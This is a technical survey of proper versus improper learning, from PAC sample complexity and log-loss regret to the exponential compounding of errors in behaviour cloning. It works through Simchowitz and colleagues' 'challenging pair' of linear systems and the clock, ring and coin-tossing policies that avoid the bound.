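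A proper learner can still lose a logarithmic factor in the number of examples. *Majority-of-Three* (2024) notes that in general all proper learners miss the optimal bound, not only those that minimise the training error. In *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015), Steve Hanneke gave the first learner to reach it, a majority vote of classifiers trained on many subsamples. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026), in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal*, prove that three classifiers are enough. Their learner splits the sample into three equal blocks, fits a classifier to each block without error, and takes the majority vote. The vote may fall outside the class even though each classifier belongs to it. For example, the majority of three half-planes usually has a bent boundary.

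For half-planes, a proper learner can be optimal, so the bent boundary is unnecessary. *Proper Learning, Helly Number, and an Optimal SVM Bound* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) shows that, under general conditions, a proper learner can achieve the optimal dependence on $\varepsilon$ if and only if a geometric quantity of the class, its dual Helly number, is bounded. Half-spaces in any fixed dimension meet this condition, and the support vector machine, a fast, standard method, is a proper learner that attains the bound. With more than two labels, voting does not always work. Asilis and colleagues cite a result that some learnable classes cannot be learned by any combination of finitely many proper learners.

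The logarithmic factor also depends on how the learner gets its examples. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* explains why a learner that chooses which points to have labelled loses nothing by being proper. An improper learner with an exponentially fast rate must correctly label every point of a finite representative set. Since the class contains the target function, some member of the class gives exactly these labels, and the learner can return that member instead.

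### An expert outside the class

Let $b$ be the distance from the expert $g$ to the class. Every proper learner has an error of at least $b$. If an improper estimate $h$ has an error of $e=\|h-g\|$, then some member of the class lies within about $e+b$ of $h$, and the triangle inequality gives

$$\|p-g\|\ \le\ b+2e.$$

The square of the right-hand side is $b^2+4be+4e^2$. If the expert belongs to the class, then $b=0$ and the squared error is of order $e^2$. If not, the bound allows the squared error to exceed the unavoidable $b^2$ by an amount of order $e$, which is much larger than $e^2$ when $e$ is small.

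The excess can be this large. Statisticians have studied how to use $n$ noisy examples to predict almost as well as the best of $M$ fixed functions. *Learning by mirror averaging* shows that if the learner must select one of the functions, its worst-case excess squared error is at least of order $\sqrt{(\ln M)/n}$. Choosing the function that best fits the examples attains this rate. A learner that may average the functions can achieve $(\ln M)/n$, which *Aggregation for Gaussian regression* (2007) lists as the optimal rate. For 100 functions and 10,000 examples, the two rates are 0.021 and 0.0005, ignoring constants. *Optimal exponential bounds for aggregation of density estimators* (2014) proves the same limit on selection for estimating a probability density.

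Two functions are enough to see why selection is slow. Let the outcome be $+1$ with probability $\tfrac12+\gamma$ and $-1$ otherwise, where $\gamma$ is small and its sign unknown, and let the learner choose between the constants $+1$ and $-1$. The better constant has a squared error of $2-4|\gamma|$ and the worse one $2+4|\gamma|$. With 10,000 examples and $|\gamma|=0.005$, the majority of the examples points the wrong way about 16 per cent of the time. Each such mistake costs 0.04, so the average excess is about 0.006. With a hundred times as many examples, an adversary can make $\gamma$ ten times smaller, and the excess only falls to a tenth. The average of the two constants is 0, which has a squared error of 1 and so beats both. (If the expert did belong to the class, and every outcome was $+1$ or every outcome was $-1$, a single example would settle the matter.)

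Averaging also has weaknesses. After each example, a classical method called the progressive mixture rule averages the functions, weighting each by how well it has predicted so far. Its final predictor is the mean of these averages. The expected excess is of order $(\ln M)/n$, but Audibert's *No fast exponential deviation inequalities for the progressive mixture rule* shows that the excess can still be of order $1/\sqrt n$ on unlucky samples. These samples may matter more than the expectation to a user who trains only once.

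The gap is even wider for log loss. *Logistic Regression* (Foster, Kale and colleagues, 2018) considers a forecaster that, in each of $n$ rounds, sees an input $x_t$ with $d$ features, gives probabilities for the possible outcomes, and then learns the outcome. The comparison class consists of linear predictors whose weights have a norm of at most $B$, which limits how confident they can be. The forecaster's *regret* is its total log loss minus that of the best predictor in the class. A proper forecaster must choose one weight vector before it sees $x_t$. Its regret can be of order $\sqrt n$ once $B$ is at least of order $\ln n$, according to a lower bound the paper cites from Hazan and co-authors (2014). Foster and colleagues give an improper forecaster whose regret is of order $d\ln(Bn)$. With a million rounds, ten features and $B=20$, the bounds are about 1,000 for the proper forecaster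 and 170 for the improper one, again without constants.

The class has a gap here that is easy to overlook. The weight vectors form a convex set, but the forecasts do not. The average of a steep logistic curve and the constant forecast of one half levels off near 75 per cent, and no logistic curve through the same midpoint does that. The improper forecaster can use such averages. For a finite class of $N$ rules, it weights rule $i$ by $e^{-L_i}$, where $L_i$ is the rule's log loss so far, and forecasts the weighted average of their probabilities. Since $e^{-L_i}$ is the probability that rule $i$ has given to everything that has happened, the forecaster's total loss works out exactly as

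$$-\ln\Big(\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N e^{-L_i}\Big)\ \le\ \min_i L_i+\ln N .$$

The inequality keeps only the best rule's term in the sum, so the regret is at most $\ln N$ for any number of rounds. Foster and colleagues apply the same idea to the continuum of linear predictors, and convert the result into an excess risk of order $d\ln(Bn)/n$ for examples from a fixed distribution. They describe their algorithm as polynomial-time but not practical. *Efficient improper learning for online logistic regression* (2020) proposes a method that instead fits a single new weight vector for each input, after adding that input to the data with both possible outcomes.

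The lower bound against proper forecasters does not apply to an expert inside the class. *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression* (2023) points out that the bound relies on misspecification, meaning outcomes that no predictor in the class describes correctly. Noisy labels do not always favour improper learners. *Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (2026) finds that, in three models where some of the training data may be corrupted, the member of the class with the fewest training errors is optimal among deterministic answers. If learners may randomize their answers, however, mixtures of members of the class fall short of the optimum, and the paper's learners use mixtures of majority votes.

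### The imitation theorem and a robot in practice

The problem families of Simchowitz and colleagues satisfy all four conditions. The functions $g$ that determine the opening action form a convex class, and the error is a root-mean-square distance. The distribution of starting states is the same throughout a family, so an algorithm can have it built in. The expert is deterministic, belongs to the class and leaves no noise in the recordings. (The full policy class need not be convex, since the average of $\pi_{g,1}$ and $\pi_{g,2}$ can fall outside it. This does not matter on the expert's states, where the two policies act identically.)

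People who train real robots can usually assume much less. Squared distance is a common training loss, although policies that predict actions as discrete tokens generally use log loss. The policy class consists of neural networks of a fixed size, and the average of two such networks is generally not a network of that size. Engineers know the distribution of states only from the recordings. They could photograph thousands of starting positions without an expert, but they would need the expert to act to sample later states.

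Realisability is perhaps the assumption least likely to hold. Human demonstrators may switch between strategies, for instance by passing an obstacle sometimes on the left and sometimes on the right, and a class of deterministic policies does not contain such an expert.

A diffusion policy, which samples its actions from a learned distribution, may therefore fit held-back recordings better than a proper learner without contradicting the theorem. Simchowitz and colleagues write that people usually choose such policies because they can represent several strategies. That reason does not apply to the families in their paper, where each expert follows a single smooth, deterministic strategy.

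## How an optimal fit becomes unstable when the policy runs

A proper learner that fits the expert's recordings as well as possible can still fail when its policy runs, because the recordings are consistent with two systems that need opposite reactions off the expert's path. Simchowitz and colleagues reduce this conflict to a pair of two-dimensional linear systems, which they call the challenging pair. This pair shows most of the mechanism behind their general theorem.

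### The challenging pair

Write the state as $x=(p,q)$. We can think of $q$ as a position along a track and of $p$ as the distance to the side of it. System $i$, where $i$ is 1 or 2, moves by $x_{t+1}=A_ix_t+u_t$, and its expert plays $u_t=K_ix_t$. The matrices depend on a number $\mu$ between 0 and $\tfrac12$:

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1+\mu&\tfrac32\mu\\-\tfrac32\mu&1-2\mu\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-(1-\tfrac14\mu)&\tfrac32\mu\\0&1-2\mu\end{pmatrix},$$

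$$K_1=\begin{pmatrix}-(1+\mu)&-\tfrac32\mu\\\tfrac32\mu&0\end{pmatrix},\quad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}1-\tfrac14\mu&-\tfrac32\mu\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

For $\mu=\tfrac14$, the value in the formal construction, they are

$$A_1=\begin{pmatrix}1.25&0.375\\-0.375&0.5\end{pmatrix},\quad A_2=\begin{pmatrix}-0.9375&0.375\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix},$$

$$K_1=\begin{pmatrix}-1.25&-0.375\\0.375&0\end{pmatrix},\quad K_2=\begin{pmatrix}0.9375&-0.375\\0&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

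The top-left entry of $A_i$ is the factor by which $p$ changes in one step on its own. The top-right entry is the effect of $q$ on $p$, and the bottom-left entry is the effect of $p$ on $q$.

A linear system forgets disturbances exponentially fast exactly when all its eigenvalues are below 1 in absolute value. Both eigenvalues of $A_1$ are 0.875, and those of $A_2$ are $-0.9375$ and 0.5, so each system is stable when left alone. Each is also stable with its own expert, and the two controlled systems are in fact the same:

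$$A_1+K_1=A_2+K_2=\begin{pmatrix}0&0\\0&0.5\end{pmatrix}.$$

Either expert removes a sideways displacement in a single step and halves $q$. (A stable system need not shrink a disturbance at once. If nobody acts on system 1, a sideways nudge of 1 first grows to about 1.6 over five steps, and only then dies away, to about 0.03 after fifty. The constant $C$ in the definition of exponential incremental stability allows for this.)

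The recordings cover the two systems only on the line $p=0$, where they look identical. From the state $(0,1)$, both experts play $(-0.375,\,0)$ and arrive at $(0,\,0.5)$, then play $(-0.1875,\,0)$ and arrive at $(0,\,0.25)$, and so on. The experts act differently off the line. For example, at $(1,0)$ the first pushes $p$ down by 1.25, while the second pushes it up by 0.9375.

### What happens to a sideways error

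Suppose that a learner returns a linear policy and that this policy copies the expert on the line. Its matrix must then have the form

$$\hat K=\begin{pmatrix}a&-0.375\\b&0\end{pmatrix},$$

where the recordings leave $a$ and $b$ open. Adding $\hat K$ to $A_1$ and $A_2$ makes the top-right entry zero in both cases, so $q$ no longer affects $p$. In system 1 the sideways error then follows $p_{t+1}=(1.25+a)\,p_t$, and in system 2 it follows $p_{t+1}=(-0.9375+a)\,p_t$. The first rule is stable only if $a$ lies between $-2.25$ and $-0.25$. The second is stable only if $a$ lies between $-0.0625$ and $1.9375$. These ranges don't overlap, so no linear policy can copy the expert on the line and be stable in both systems. The other open entry, $b$, makes no difference to this.

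A proper learner must choose one of the two experts, and if it chooses the wrong one, the sideways error grows by a factor of 2.1875 at every step. An improper learner can reduce this factor to 1.09375 in absolute value by placing $a$ halfway between the two experts, at about $-0.156$. No other choice of $a$ gives a smaller factor in the worse of the two systems. The table gives the factors for $\mu=\tfrac14$, calculated from the matrices. For the policy that never acts, whose $p$ and $q$ remain coupled, it gives the largest eigenvalue.

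| Policy | Copies the expert on the line | Factor per step in system 1 | Factor per step in system 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First expert, $K_1$ | yes | 0 | 2.19 |
| Second expert, $K_2$ | yes | 2.19 | 0 |
| Best compromise | yes | 1.094 | 1.094 |
| No action at all | no | 0.875 | 0.938 |

The best compromise multiplies an error by exactly $1+\tfrac38\mu$ per step, or by about 88 over fifty steps. The paper's proposition on the pair gives a looser bound of $1+\mu/4$ per step, which is 1.0625 here and compounds to about 21 over fifty steps.

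The compromise is improper but still a simple policy, and this mild improperness slows the error's growth without stopping it. An initial error of 0.01 grows past 1 in six steps with the wrong expert and in 52 with the compromise. Reducing the initial error to 0.001 adds three steps with the wrong expert and 26 with the compromise.

Slower error growth isn't always better. A proper learner that picks one of the experts by coin toss is right half the time, and the sideways error then vanishes in one step. The compromise is unstable in both systems. If the cost of a step cannot exceed 1, the coin toss is better over a long enough run, because it leads to the maximum cost in only half the cases.

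### Why doing nothing is stable and copying is not

The policy in the last row of the table always plays zero. Both systems are stable on their own, so this policy is safe in either, and a learner can know this without knowing which system it has. But the policy doesn't imitate the expert. At $(0,1)$ the expert plays $(-0.375,\,0)$, so the zero policy is off by 0.375 on a state that the expert visits. In system 1, a run of the zero policy from $(0,1)$ drifts sideways by up to 1.18, after seven or eight steps, before it returns, while the expert never leaves the line. The zero policy's error therefore stays bounded over any horizon, but it remains large however much data the learner has.

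The expert's action on the line makes copying dangerous. On its own, $p$ would grow by a quarter per step in system 1, because the top-left entry of $A_1$ is 1.25. The coupling with $q$ prevents this, since a positive $p$ pushes $q$ down and the lower $q$ then pulls $p$ back. When $q$ is not zero, the expert cancels $q$'s push on $p$ to stay on the line. An imitator that copies this action also removes $q$'s restraint on $p$. The first expert compensates with a strong correction, $-1.25p$. An imitator can determine that it needs a correction, but not which direction it should take.

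In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning (when the action space is continuous)*, their slides for the paper, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie describe this as a tension between fidelity to the expert's data and stabilising motions that the data do not contain. The *gap metric*, a classical tool in control theory for studying when a single controller can stabilise two different systems, would not detect a conflict here, since a controller that does nothing stabilises both. The conflict arises only when the controller must also agree with the expert on the line.

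### Where the first error comes from

A purely linear problem would not be enough for a theorem. If a learner with noiseless recordings copied the linear experts exactly on the line and every run started there, $p$ would stay at zero and there would be no error to amplify. The error comes from the regression problem in the opening action. In runs that start in the ball, the expert's first action moves the system exactly to the origin, but a learner whose estimate of $g$ is off by $\delta$ moves it to a point about $\delta$ to the side of the line, where the dynamics of the challenging pair can amplify the error.

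For smooth functions of $k$ variables with $s$ bounded derivatives, the best achievable $\delta$ is typically of order $n^{-s/k}$, as derived earlier. The theorem also requires errors of this size to be common. Costs are bounded, so an error that is already as bad as possible cannot get worse, and a rare error contributes little to the average however much it grows. Functions that take only the values $\pm1$ on an infinite set of points would therefore not work here. Their optimal error also shrinks with more data, but only because full-sized mistakes become rarer.

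With smooth functions, the learner makes small errors in many places, because the gaps between examples where a bump could go undetected make up a fixed share of the ball. If we divide the ball into $n$ equal cells, about 37 per cent of them are still empty after $n$ random examples. So a fixed share of runs from the ball begins with an error of order $n^{-s/k}$, however large $n$ is.

An unstable system has a resting point, and the error would not grow if a constant offset in the policy happened to move this point to the state that the first error produces. To rule this out, the full construction includes a hidden sign as well as the hidden choice between the two systems. The sign determines whether the first error $\delta$ moves the next state sideways by $(1+\tau)\delta$ or $(1-\tau)\delta$, where $\tau$ is a small constant. The expert makes no error, so its recordings don't depend on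 the sign. Two runs of the same policy, one for each sign, begin $2\tau\delta$ apart, so they cannot both start at the resting point, and the distance between them grows exponentially.

The same comparison explains why adding noise with the same spread in every state does not help. If both runs receive the same random draws, the noise cancels in their difference, so they still move apart. Once they are far apart, at least one must be far from the origin.

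The theorem also allows nonlinear policies. Near the origin, the mean of a smooth policy is nearly linear, so if it follows the expert closely along a short segment of the line, its slope along the line must be close to the expert's. The calculation for $\hat K$ then applies approximately until the state is far enough from the origin for the curvature to matter. Simchowitz and colleagues make this precise with an argument that others developed to show how quickly gradient descent moves away from a saddle point.

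### The two theorems

Theorem 1 combines these pieces. For any whole numbers $k\ge1$ and $s\ge2$, let $\varepsilon_n=n^{-s/k}$. Then there is a family of problems in $k+2$ dimensions, with a fixed cost function, in which every system is exponentially stable both alone and with its own expert. The experts and dynamics are all deterministic, Lipschitz and smooth, with shared constants. For every number of recordings $n$ and every horizon $H\ge2$, the following hold.

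- Some proper algorithm has an expected expert-distribution error of at most $C_1\varepsilon_n$ on every problem in the family.
- For every algorithm that returns simple policies with Lipschitz constant $L$ and smoothness $M$, there is a problem in the family on which its expected execution error is at least

$$C_2\,\min\Big\{1.05^H\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend only on $k$ and $s$. The first part is the good fit from the earlier sections, where the best proper algorithm performs as well as the best algorithm of any kind. The second part applies to that same algorithm, because in these families proper algorithms return simple policies.

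Offsetting the factor $1.05^H$ with more data takes many more recordings. With four variables and two derivatives, $\varepsilon_n$ is $1/\sqrt n$, so extending the run by 100 steps takes about 17,000 times as many recordings to keep the first term in the minimum constant. Even when the fitting problem is easy, this term becomes large on long enough runs. With one variable and five derivatives, a hundred recordings bring $\varepsilon_n$ down to $10^{-10}$, but $1.05^H\varepsilon_n$ exceeds 1 after 472 steps.

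The ceiling $1/(ML^2)$ reflects the learner's other option, imitating less faithfully. A policy could output zero near the origin, where the systems are stable on their own, and return to the expert's rule further out. To do this within a radius $r$, its slope must change over a distance of about $r$, which requires a smoothness constant of order $1/r$. An $M$-smooth policy therefore cannot shrink this region much below $1/M$, and its errors there are of about that size. As $M$ grows, the ceiling falls towards zero, so the theorem places no useful limit on policies whose slope can change abruptly.

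An average can hide a few catastrophes among many harmless runs. Theorem 2 shows that this isn't what happens here. For the same family and the same cost, every run of the expert costs exactly zero. Yet for any algorithm that returns simple policies, there is a problem in the family on which the cost of a run is at least

$$C_3\,\min\Big\{1.05^H\,\varepsilon_n,\ \frac{1}{ML^2}\Big\}$$

with probability at least $C_4$, over the recordings and the run together. The constants again depend only on $k$ and $s$, so the probability does not shrink as $n$ or $H$ grows. The bound on the average in Theorem 1 follows from this one by Markov's inequality.

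Both results come from Theorem 1.A. Its first half establishes that the risks are equal on the expert's states. Its second half gives a bound that grows as $(17/16)^{H-2}$, or by a factor of 1.0625 per step after the opening, up to a ceiling of order $1/(L^2Md)$ in $d$ dimensions. (The proof's intermediate constants correspond to $\mu=\tfrac12$, although the construction sets $\mu=\tfrac14$. This seems harmless, because the exact factor at $\mu=\tfrac14$ is 1.094, which is larger than 1.0625.) The bound also holds if the cost of a run is its worst single step, so it does not come from adding up many small costs over a long run.

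The slides give the growth as $2^H$ for stable systems too. In the challenging pair, that rate holds for a proper learner that picks the wrong expert, but not for simple policies in general. Even at $\mu=\tfrac12$, the largest value allowed, growth under the best compromise is less than a factor of 1.19 per step. The paper proves a factor of $2^H$ only for systems that are unstable on their own.

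### What a learner would need to know

The theorem restricts only the policy that a learner returns, so it applies to behaviour cloning, offline reinforcement learning, and inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction. An offline reinforcement learner also has a cost function, but this function is the same for every problem in the family, so it does not help the learner tell the two systems apart.

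The missing information is which dynamics the policy will face. In the challenging pair this is a single bit. A learner that knew it had system 1 could take the first expert's reaction, and its errors would stay under control. The paper has a general bound for this case. If the system with the *imitator* in the loop is exponentially stable with constants $C$ and $\rho$, and the imitator is $L$-Lipschitz, then

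$$R_{\text{cost}}\ \le\ \frac{C\,(2+L)}{1-\rho}\,R_{\text{expert}}$$

for every horizon. For the first expert's rule in system 1, we can take $C=1$, $\rho=0.5$ and $L\approx1.35$, and the factor is about 6.7, compared with the unlimited growth that the same rule causes in system 2.

A proper learner that has to guess the system cannot rely on this bound because, as Simchowitz and colleagues remark, the assumptions make each expert stable only with its own dynamics.

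Reinforcement learning theorists often assume that the learner's expected future cost, its *Q-function*, changes only moderately when a single action changes a little. If this holds for the learned policy, a small expert-distribution error implies a small execution error. In the theorem's two systems, the assumption holds for the zero policy, but any simple policy that fits the recordings well violates it in at least one of them. A well-behaved system and expert are therefore not enough to justify the assumption.

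### Is the construction contrived?

The theorem shows that such problems exist, not that they are common. In the abstract of the conference version, Simchowitz and colleagues write that "there exist" stable dynamics and smooth experts with this property. Problems built to prove a theorem might be difficult because of some defect that no engineer would encounter.

Several common causes of instability are absent here. The dynamics are stable, smooth and controllable in one step, meaning that for any two states, some action of moderate size leads directly from the first to the second. According to the paper, a little more work shows that this action is unique and varies smoothly with the two states. So the system isn't hard to control for someone who knows its dynamics.

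The second system does look odd. Left alone on the $p$ axis, it throws $p$ to the opposite side of the track at every step. In two dimensions, no system whose state moves continuously between steps can behave like $A_2$, because $A_2$ has a negative determinant and so turns the plane over like a page. But the mechanism doesn't depend on this. Consider another pair, which is not from the paper:

$$p_{t+1}=1.05\,p_t+\sigma\,(0.1\,q_t+u_t),\qquad q_{t+1}=0.9\,q_t-0.1\,\sigma\,p_t,$$

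where $\sigma$ is either $+1$ or $-1$. The two systems are mirror images of each other, as if the learner did not know whether its sensor counts left or right as positive. Both are stable without any action. The expert plays $u=-0.1q-0.15\,\sigma p$, which keeps the system on the line $p=0$ once it is there, and on that line its actions do not reveal $\sigma$. An imitator that copies them plays $u=-0.1q+ap$ for some $a$, so its sideways error changes by a factor of $1.05+\sigma a$. For one of the two signs, that is at least 1.05. An imitator with the wrong expert's reaction has a factor of 1.20. This system moves gradually, and a reversed sensor is not an exotic thing to be wrong about.

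The demonstrations are a more serious weakness. In the challenging pair they never leave the line, whereas real experts wobble. At the state $(0.001,\,0)$, the first expert would push $p$ down and the second would push it up, so a single recording containing that state would let the learner choose the right expert and remove the sideways growth. The demonstrations are also adapted to the learners that the proof shows to fail, since the segment on which the recordings start gets shorter as $M$ and $L$ grow. Another theorem in the same paper shows that behaviour cloning avoids the exponential growth when the expert's states are sufficiently spread out, so the result has little bearing on a robot whose recordings cover the neighbourhood of its path well.

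Experiments give some evidence that the general pattern is real. Simchowitz and colleagues cite earlier work by Block and co-authors (2023), which found that the difficulty of behaviour cloning comes from feedback between the dynamics and an imperfect imitator, even if the dynamics themselves are not unstable. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* also treats exponential compounding as a problem that practical methods have to overcome. Both works share authors with the original paper, though, so neither is fully independent support. Neither establishes how often real recordings contain as little information about sideways errors as the theorem requires.

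## Three improper policies that stop the errors growing, and their limits

The exponential lower bound covers only simple policies. A policy can avoid it by being non-Markovian or non-smooth, or by using noise that depends on the state. Simchowitz and colleagues first show how this works in a system small enough to follow by hand, then extend the idea to the problem family in their main theorem.

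### One number and an unknown sign

The state of this system is a single number, which moves by

$$x_{t+1}=\xi\rho\,x_t+u_t .$$

The learner knows the factor $\rho>1$ but not the sign $\xi$, which is $+1$ or $-1$. An earlier mistake has left the system at $x_1=\varepsilon$, and the policy has to bring it back to zero, where the expert would be. We use $\rho=1.5$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$.

A linear reaction $u=kx$ multiplies the state by $1.5+k$ if $\xi=+1$ and by $-1.5+k$ if $\xi=-1$. The larger of these factors in absolute value is $1.5+|k|$, so for one of the signs the error grows at least 1.5-fold per step. Even with the best choice, $k=0$ (doing nothing), the error reaches 0.58 after ten steps. Any smooth deterministic policy has the same problem, because near zero it is almost linear.

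Unlike the systems of the main theorem, this one is unstable without control, but it still captures how their sideways error evolves. In the challenging pair, a policy that copies the expert on the line multiplies the sideways error by $1.25+a$ or $-0.9375+a$. Setting $a=k-0.15625$ turns these factors into $k+1.09375$ and $k-1.09375$, so the sideways error obeys the scalar equation exactly, with $\rho\approx1.094$.

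### Alternating between the two reactions

A policy that depends on the time step can try both reactions in turn. Suppose it plays $u=-1.5x$ at odd steps and $u=1.5x$ at even steps. If $\xi=+1$, the first action cancels the error. If $\xi=-1$, the first action moves the state to $-0.03$, and the second brings it to exactly zero. The state then stays at zero, because both reactions to zero are zero. The error never exceeds $2\rho\varepsilon=0.03$, however long the run is. The policy is smooth and deterministic at each step, so the only restriction it breaks is the Markovian one.

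A policy with a memory can do better by working out the sign. After one step it knows $x_1$, $u_1$ and $x_2$, and

$$\frac{x_2-u_1}{x_1}=\xi\rho .$$

From the second step on, it plays minus this ratio times the current state. If its first action is zero, the state goes to $0.015$ or $-0.015$ and then to zero. This method, which control engineers call adaptive control, works even if the learner does not know $\rho$, because the ratio contains both $\rho$ and the sign. The expert's recordings contain no information about $\xi$, but the imitator can determine it from one step of its own run if the state is not already zero.

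### Rings around zero

A policy with neither clock nor memory can use the size of the error as a clock, because a wrong reaction always makes the error larger. Simchowitz and colleagues call this *concentric stabilisation*. They divide the distances from zero into intervals, each $(2\rho)^2$ times as far out as the one inside it. With $\rho=1.5$ that factor is 9, and the intervals run from $1/9$ to 1, from $1/81$ to $1/9$, and so on towards zero. The policy plays $-1.5x$ in the first interval, $+1.5x$ in the second, and keeps alternating.

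The starting error of 0.01 lies in the third interval, so the policy plays $-1.5x$. If $\xi=-1$, this action is wrong and the state becomes $-0.03$. But its magnitude, 0.03, lies in the second interval, where the policy reacts with the opposite sign, so the next state is zero. The peak is again 0.03.

The error grows more from some starting points. From 0.002, a wrong reaction leads to 0.006 in absolute value, which is still in the third interval, so the policy repeats the wrong reaction and the error reaches 0.018. This is in the next interval, where the policy removes the error. In general the error can grow by a factor of up to $(2\rho)^2=9$, and it is zero from the fourth state on.

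This policy is deterministic and Markovian, but it is not smooth, because its reaction changes sign at infinitely many points that crowd together near zero. One can round off the jumps away from zero, and according to Simchowitz and colleagues, the smoothness constant this requires is proportional to $1/x^2$. So the better a learner fits the recordings, the smaller the errors its policy has to handle, and the rougher the policy must be close to the expert's path. This agrees with the ceiling in their main theorem, which falls as the permitted smoothness constant rises.

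### Tossing a coin at every step

The remaining policy is Markovian and has a smooth mean. At each step it plays $1.5x$ or $-1.5x$ with equal probability. One of these actions takes the state to zero and the other triples its absolute value. Similarly, a gambler who keeps staking everything on a fair coin has constant expected wealth but eventually loses it all. The policy is called *benevolent gambler's ruin* because it eventually loses the error instead.

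The mean action is zero in every state, so it is a perfectly smooth function of the state. The spread of the actions grows with the state's distance from zero, so the noise depends on the state and the policy is not simple. The table tracks the error, starting from 0.01. The last column caps the error at 1, to match the bounded costs in the theorems.

| Steps taken | Probability that the error is not yet zero | Its size in that case | Mean size | Mean size, capped at 1 |
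|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 1/2 | 0.03 | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.09 | 0.023 | 0.023 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.27 | 0.034 | 0.034 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0.81 | 0.051 | 0.051 |
| 5 | 1/32 | 2.43 | 0.076 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | 590 | 0.58 | 0.001 |

Without the cap, the mean grows 1.5-fold per step and reaches 0.58 after ten steps, just as it would if the policy did nothing. But by then nearly all of that mean comes from one run in a thousand. With the cap, the mean peaks at 0.051 and then halves at every step. Its sum over a run of any length is about 0.19.

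To see how the peak depends on $\varepsilon$, note that after $t$ steps the capped mean is

$$2^{-t}\min\{1,\ (2\rho)^t\varepsilon\}.$$

This rises until $(2\rho)^t=1/\varepsilon$ and falls afterwards. The turning point is at $t=\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\ln(2\rho)$, where the expression equals

$$2^{-\ln(1/\varepsilon)/\ln(2\rho)}=\varepsilon^{\,\ln 2/\ln(2\rho)} .$$

For $\rho=1.5$ the exponent is 0.63 and the bound is 0.055. The table stays a little below it because the turning point falls between two whole steps. (The exponent in the paper contains a misprint. Its numerator is $\log\rho$, and $\log\rho/\log(2\rho)$ is the amount by which the correct exponent falls short of 1.)

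Extra data helps less when the exponent is below 1. If the initial error shrinks a hundredfold, so does the peak under the alternating policy, but the bound for the coin-tossing policy shrinks only about 18-fold. If the initial error falls as $1/\sqrt n$ with the number of recordings, cutting the alternating policy's peak to a tenth takes 100 times as many recordings, while cutting the coin-tossing policy's bound to a tenth takes about 1,500 times as many.

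### Back to the stable systems

In the challenging pair, the policy tries the two experts' reactions in turn, playing the first expert's at odd steps and the second's at even steps. In system 1, this removes a sideways error of 0.01 in one step. In system 2, the same error grows to 0.022 and then vanishes, leaving a deviation of 0.004 along the line, which then halves at each step.

At each step, the coin-tossing policy plays an action that one of the two candidate experts would have played. It is improper only because the policy as a whole matches neither expert. A proper learner can also toss a coin to choose between the experts, but it has to do so once, before deployment, and then follow the chosen expert throughout. The coin-tossing policy chooses again at every step, so a run goes badly wrong only after repeated unlucky tosses.

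Proposition H.1 in the paper extends all three ideas to the full construction behind the main theorem. The learner estimates the opening action by a proper regression, as before. Around the origin, it copies the behaviour both experts share and adds a switching reaction to the sideways error. On runs that start on the line, the policy matches the expert exactly. On other runs, the opening action leaves a sideways error of the order of the regression error, which the switching reaction corrects. With clocks or rings, this takes at most three steps.

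The resulting bound on the execution error is of order

$$\varepsilon_{n/3}+e^{-cn}$$

for the clock and the rings, and of order $\varepsilon_{n/3}^{1-q}+e^{-cn}$ for the coin, where $q$ lies strictly between 0 and 1. The horizon appears in neither. The bound for the clock also holds for action chunking with three actions at a time, a small case of the technique that Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2026), in *Action Chunking and Data Augmentation Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, analyse for robots.

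The proof is only a sketch, and the part on rings omits a detail. The proposition requires a Lipschitz policy, but a policy that jumps at the edge of every ring is not Lipschitz, and the sketch does not carry out the rounding. This does not affect the clock, which needs no jumps.

The proposition shows only that this family of stable systems cannot be used to prove that improper policies fail. They might still fail in another stable family, and Simchowitz and colleagues list the question of when complex policies help among their open problems.

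### What noise cannot do

The uncapped mean in the table grew exactly as fast as with no action at all. This is no accident. Suppose that a policy's mean action is $kx$ and that it adds noise $Z$ with mean zero, whose distribution may depend on the state in any way. By Jensen's inequality,

$$\mathbb E\,\big|(\xi\rho+k)x+Z\big|\ \ge\ |\xi\rho+k|\,|x| .$$

The mean error therefore still grows at least 1.5-fold per step for one of the signs. Noise can only concentrate that growth in a few very bad runs, which add little to the average when the cost is capped. If an error of 590 were 590 times as bad as an error of 1, the coin would be no better than doing nothing.

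Theorem 3 turns this into a lower bound for the stable family. It covers policies whose means are Lipschitz and smooth and whose noise may vary with the state, provided the noise meets an anti-concentration condition. A random number is $(\alpha,p)$-*anti-concentrated* if it lies at least $\alpha$ standard deviations from its mean with probability at least $p$. The condition requires that a policy's random actions in any two states can be paired so that their difference has this property in every direction. Gaussian policies whose spread depends on the state meet the condition with $\alpha=1/\sqrt2$ and $p=1/12$, and the coin-tossing policy meets it with $\alpha=1$ and $p=1/4$.

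The condition is there because a smooth mean is a weak requirement. Let $a(x)$ be the action of the ring policy, and consider a policy that plays $a(x)$ with probability 0.99 and $-99\,a(x)$ with probability 0.01. Its mean is zero everywhere, yet 99 per cent of the time it behaves like the ring policy, which is not smooth. Making the compensating action rarer and larger makes the policy behave like the ring policy even more often, but it also pushes $\alpha$ or $p$ towards zero. Simchowitz and colleagues conjecture that a stricter definition of smoothness would make the condition unnecessary. Such a definition might also exclude the coin. If we measure how far the coin's distribution of actions moves as the state changes, that distance has a kink at zero, like the absolute value.

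For enough recordings, every algorithm that returns such policies meets a problem in the family on which the root-mean-square cost is at least

$$C\,\min\Big\{1.05^H\varepsilon_n,\ \varepsilon_n^{\,1-\eta}\Big\},\qquad \eta=\frac{1}{C'\,(1+\ln\frac{1}{\alpha p})} .$$

For simple policies, the ceiling on this kind of bound did not depend on the amount of data. Here it falls to zero as the data grow, but more slowly than the expert-distribution error does, because its exponent is below 1.

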